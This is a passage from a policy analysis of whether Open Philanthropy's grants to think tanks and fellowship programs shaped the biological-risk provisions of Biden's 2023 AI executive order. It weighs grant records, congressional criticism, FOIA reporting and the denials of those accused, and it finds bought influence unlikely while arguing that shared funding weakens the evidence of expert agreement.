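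The Energy Department had mixed interests. Stevens wanted to pool large amounts of scientific data for AI systems to learn from, and strict security reviews could have hindered that. Turk, however, told the Senate that the department was already "curating safe data sets for AI training". The instructions for the Academies' study reflect both concerns. One clause covers the dangers of using federal data, and the next covers opportunities to "coordinate data and high-performance computing resources" in defending against biological threats. High-performance computing is the laboratories' specialty, so this phrase is the best sign of their influence in section 4.4(a), but anyone who had attended one of their briefings could have written it.

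The most detailed public proposal on dangerous biological data came after the order. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *DOE FASST Initiative RFI* (2024), a response to the Energy Department about its planned AI program, proposed a category of "highly sensitive biological data", defined by the type of pathogen and by what the data reveal about it. The center may have held this view a year earlier, but a document from November 2024 does not establish that it gave the idea to the order's drafters.

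## Did one funder stand behind the outside advisers?

The Johns Hopkins center, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, RAND and CSET had all taken money from Open Philanthropy before Biden signed the order. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, makes grants mainly from the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, which led critics to suspect that an AI investor was paying for the advice Washington received.

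No public document shows Open Philanthropy asking anyone to support a biological provision. But its grants make agreement among these groups weaker evidence than it first appears.

### The grants

Open Philanthropy is closely aligned with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Many effective altruists worry about rare catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that people can't control.

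Most of the table comes from the funder's own pages, such as Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University* and *RAND Corporation* by Good Ventures, the couple's foundation. The entry for the biodefense commission comes from Longterm Wiki, which copies the funder's database. Bordelon's Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) gives the date of the biosecurity gift to RAND.

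| Recipient | Date | Amount | Before the order? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | January 2017 | $16 million | Yes | Open Philanthropy |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), biosecurity | October 2017 | $6 million | Yes | Open Philanthropy |
| CSET, launch | January 2019 | $55 million | Yes | Open Philanthropy |
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | September 2019 | $20.2 million | Yes | Open Philanthropy |
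| NTI, biosecurity | By August 2020 | $8 million | Yes | Open Philanthropy |
| CSET | January 2021 | $8 million | Yes | Open Philanthropy |
| CSET | August 2021 | $38.9 million | Yes | Open Philanthropy |
| Technology policy fellowship, later Horizon | January 2022 | $2.9 million | Yes | Open Philanthropy |
| Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense | July 2022 | $5.2 million | Yes | Longterm Wiki |
| RAND, emerging technology | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Yes | Good Ventures |
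| RAND, biosecurity | May 2023 | $10 million, later listed as $14 million | At least $10 million | Bordelon, Open Philanthropy |
| RAND, several initiatives | October 2023 | $10.5 million | Unclear | Good Ventures |
| RAND, emerging technology | April 2024 | $2.5 million | No | Good Ventures |

The grants that clearly came before the signing total roughly $175 million. Open Philanthropy gave the Johns Hopkins center another $10 million over three years, and it made that grant after the 2019 one and probably before the signing.

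CSET received well over half of this money, but it isn't among the groups most likely to have shaped the biological provisions, so the size of a group's grants is a poor guide to its influence on them. CSET also had other funders, including the Hewlett Foundation, whose *Georgetown University* page lists $3 million in March 2022 for the project on AI and cybersecurity that Ben Buchanan had directed. He had already left for the White House by then.

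RAND's grants are more relevant because they came in the year of the order and RAND probably drafted some of it. Jason Matheny could spend the money at his discretion. He put the April gift into a training program in technology policy and a fund for research that policymakers needed. The October gift is dated only by month, so it could have come before or after Biden signed the order on the 30th. By the time he signed, Open Philanthropy had awarded RAND between $15.5 million and $30 million, depending on the date of the October gift and on when the biosecurity gift was increased.

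The fellowships raise a different concern because they put people inside government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that grew out of Open Philanthropy's fellowship, places specialists in AI and biosecurity in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Of the 15 fellows in the first group, ten went to think tanks and other nonprofits, three to federal agencies and two to Congress. Two of the ten worked at the Johns Hopkins center and one at NTI. None went to the White House, though Open Philanthropy had told applicants that an office like OSTP might host them.

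Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, wouldn't say how much the group had spent on the fellows after the first grant. Tax records compiled by the website Granted AI give some idea, listing about $11.8 million from Good Ventures to Horizon. Most of it probably arrived in 2022, when Horizon took in $11.9 million, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*.

By October 2023, current and former fellows were working at the departments of Defense and Homeland Security, both of which the order required to commission or write studies. A fellow there could have commented on a draft of the order, but there is no evidence that one did.

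### The charge of capture

Bordelon's article appeared on 13 October 2023, 17 days before the signing, and was mostly about Congress. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, was among the critics he quoted. She thought that fear of future catastrophes would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and lost privacy. She also thought that government licensing of advanced AI, which some people in Open Philanthropy's network favored, would protect the companies already in the lead.

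The network did have close ties to two of those companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended the 2023 technology gifts to RAND, sat on Anthropic's board. Matheny joined the trust that helps oversee Anthropic in September 2023. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president and served on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, as Fortune (2025) reported. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

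In July 2024 Senator Ted Cruz took these complaints to four federal agencies, writing that large AI companies were influencing Biden's AI policy "from the inside" to suit an "anti-competitive agenda". In his letter to the National Science Foundation, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he noted that agencies had met all of the order's 180-day deadlines but had hired only 150 people for AI work, so he suspected that borrowed staff had done much of the work.

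The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows universities and some nonprofits to lend employees to a federal agency and keep paying them. Agencies don't have to report these arrangements to the government's central personnel office, so nobody has a full list. Cruz cited a March 2024 press report that Moskovitz was paying for fellows at the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the Commerce Department.

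Cruz's question was reasonable for a senator to ask, but it has little bearing on who shaped the biological provisions. He was asking about people who carried out the order, and staff who arrived after the signing can't have written it. He objected to the reporting requirements as a burden on new companies and didn't mention biology. He also named Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, whose associates at OSTP had worked on algorithmic discrimination. Open Philanthropy's critics wanted Washington to spend more time on that subject, among others, so the two donors were not promoting the same priorities.

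In his September letter to RAND, Cruz called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI (Senate Commerce Committee). He had the relationship backwards, since the money came from Moskovitz and Tuna and some of it went to OpenAI. Cruz also wrote that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million the year before. That figure is the sum of the two technology gifts cited in his footnotes and omits the biosecurity gift, which is more relevant to section 4.4.

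### The records on Buchanan

In April 2026 the Washington Examiner published the most detailed evidence so far about one of these staffing arrangements. Citing documents obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, the Examiner reported that Matheny had brought Buchanan into the White House through the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month.

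Because of the reimbursement, taxpayers ultimately paid for Buchanan's work under this arrangement. The newspaper's stronger point is that Open Philanthropy provided almost all of CSET's funding when both men worked there, so a single donor had supported the careers of two people who later held senior White House jobs. The newspaper described this as a possible conflict of interest because Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic at about the time they joined the administration.

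The records show how Buchanan got his job but don't mention the biological provisions. The newspaper connected him with a different policy, the restriction of chip exports to China, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep. Matheny had also left the White House about a year before officials said they were preparing orders on AI. Any conclusion about section 4.4 would also require drafts or emails from 2023.

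### What the accused said

RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday told Bordelon that RAND "has strict guidelines that prevent any funder from influencing our analysis or outcomes". He said Open Philanthropy's money had no bearing on RAND's recommendations about long-term AI dangers. He added that RAND had reviewed Matheny's seat on Anthropic's trust for conflicts of interest, and that Matheny had no financial stake in the company. CSET also said it had complete discretion over its research and recommendations.

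Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had taken leave from his professorship to work for American leadership in safe AI and had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules". He said he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He pointed out that Congress had passed the personnel law to bring technical academics into government, and that Trump had used it to hire AI experts too.

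Levine rejected the idea that Open Philanthropy, its funders or its grantees were acting for financial gain, and said many of its AI grantees didn't particularly share its worries about catastrophe. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from his Anthropic stake into his philanthropy. In 2025 he transferred the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

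Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the program didn't pursue particular policies or screen applicants for their beliefs about AI. In a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks", but that it also valued ideological diversity and didn't expect applicants to hold any particular view.

These denials mostly address the claim that a donor gave orders. A better defense, which the Washington Examiner itself raised, is that donors often support people who already agree with them. Open Philanthropy's account of the first CSET grant fits this well. It said it had chosen Matheny partly because he was already "unusually attentive to risks from emerging technologies".

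The same account also lists premature and harmful AI regulation as a risk of funding CSET. In 2019, at least, Open Philanthropy wasn't funding CSET to campaign for regulation.

### Testing the charge

If Open Philanthropy's funding was behind the biological provisions, most of the people who asked for them should have been its grantees. The table sorts those known to have supported the provisions before the order was signed.

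| Provision | Supporters with no known money from Open Philanthropy or Moskovitz | Supporters with such money |
|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | A federal advisory board, the health department, DNA suppliers, members of Congress from both parties | Jeff Alstott of RAND, Dewey Murdick of CSET |
| Company reports on biological tests | Google and Microsoft, among others, which had agreed to run such tests | Alstott, OpenAI, Anthropic |
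| Testing tools at the Energy Department | David Turk and Rick Stevens | None found |
| Studies of AI and biological risk | Senators Markey and Budd | None found |
| Threshold of 10^23 operations | None found | None found |

The charge doesn't hold for DNA screening. The advisory board recommended it in 2006, five years before Moskovitz and Tuna launched the organization that became Open Philanthropy, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Grants may have helped sustain interest in the idea in the years before the order, but they didn't create it.

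The company reports are harder to judge. Several companies without ties to Moskovitz accepted testing for biological risk, but the White House had negotiated the text they agreed to. The early evidence that made biological risk look urgent came largely from Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested.

Nobody is on record asking for the lower threshold, so a list of supporters doesn't show where it came from. RAND may have proposed it in one of its unpublished drafts. If so, the charge would be hardest to dismiss for this provision, because a grantee would have supplied a rule that no independent group had requested. But NTI was also a grantee, and many of its experts were doubtful about computing controls.

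Bought influence should leave other traces too. A group might change its position after receiving a grant, or ask for something that benefits the donor but is rejected by specialists he doesn't fund. Grantees might also repeat the same message even where the evidence is uncertain.

RAND comes closest to showing the first of these. On 19 April 2023, the month of RAND's first technology gift, Alstott emailed members of a rival donor's policy network a plan for licensing advanced AI. He said he had shown it to about 40 congressional staffers, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND later said this was because the plan wasn't final. Although the timing looks bad, Alstott had managed research on AI and biosecurity for the government before he joined RAND, so he probably didn't need a grant to form a view. Hiring him and Matheny seems to explain RAND's new direction better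 than the money alone does, although the money helped them do more.

The order also lacks the rule that critics thought would most benefit Moskovitz's investment, a requirement to get a license before developing a model. Levine argued that rules for the most advanced models would hurt rich companies like Anthropic, because smaller developers wouldn't be subject to them. His argument fits the order's reporting requirements, which applied only above very high thresholds. But it doesn't fully answer Raji's, because a licensing system could still stop a small company from growing into a large one. It is also hard to see how Anthropic would profit from biological provisions such as DNA screening or the reporting threshold for protein models.

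The order also did not follow the funder's known wishes very closely. In *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy* (April 2023), Muehlhauser listed measures he thought would improve the odds of a good outcome, and said the views were his own. According to the copy in Marginal Revolution's *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023), the first two were export controls on the most capable models and compulsory security features in advanced chips. The order contains neither measure, though it does define such models by a computing threshold, as he had suggested.

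The grantees' differences also suggest that the donor was not dictating a message. Alstott and Murdick gave the Senate different views of how much AI added to the danger, and the final results of RAND's chatbot experiment offered little support for Alstott's warning.

Given this evidence, Open Philanthropy is unlikely to have bought the biological provisions as a group. It much more plausibly found people who were already worried and gave them the staff and time to be heard. That is still a form of influence, because specialists with other priorities had no comparable backer.

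### Why shared money weakens agreement

An official will usually trust advice more when it comes from five groups than from one. How much more depends on whether the groups would have objected if the advice had been bad.

Suppose an ordinary expert group would endorse a sound proposal 80 percent of the time and an unsound one 40 percent of the time. Each endorsement then doubles the odds that the proposal is sound (0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2), and five independent endorsements multiply the odds by 2^5, or 32. Now suppose a donor funds only groups that already take the danger very seriously. Those groups might endorse a sound proposal 90 percent of the time and an unsound one 80 percent of the time. Each endorsement then multiplies the odds by only 1.125, and five multiply them by about 1.8.

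The percentages are invented. The effect can occur even if nobody gives instructions and all the groups are honest and competent. The official learns less from their agreement because the donor picked them partly for a view that makes agreement likely.

Money can also discourage criticism. In *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (Schreckinger, 2023), Bordelon said that Open Philanthropy's grants often came with few conditions beyond a subject to work on, but that people in Washington who doubted the focus on catastrophe had become reluctant to say so publicly because the money was hard to turn down. He thought most of the people involved sincerely believed in the danger. This is one reporter's impression, and such reluctance is hard to measure, but if he was right, officials in 2023 heard less disagreement than existed.

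Shared funding matters most for the warning that chatbots could help someone make a biological weapon. RAND and Anthropic, two of the warning's most prominent sources, had both received money from Moskovitz or his grantmaker, and they also shared some of their evidence. Officials who treated them as independent confirmation were probably too confident in the warning. Shared funding weakens the case for DNA screening much less, because many of its supporters had no money from either source.

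Later support from people outside this network is a partial check on whether others shared its concerns. President Trump revoked the order but kept DNA screening. In 2026 his White House was considering whether to require government testing of AI models before release, according to the advocacy group Encode. That would go further than anything Biden's order required of companies. But the immediate worry in 2026 was that new models could break into computer systems, so the interest in testing doesn't show that Trump's officials shared the concern about biology.
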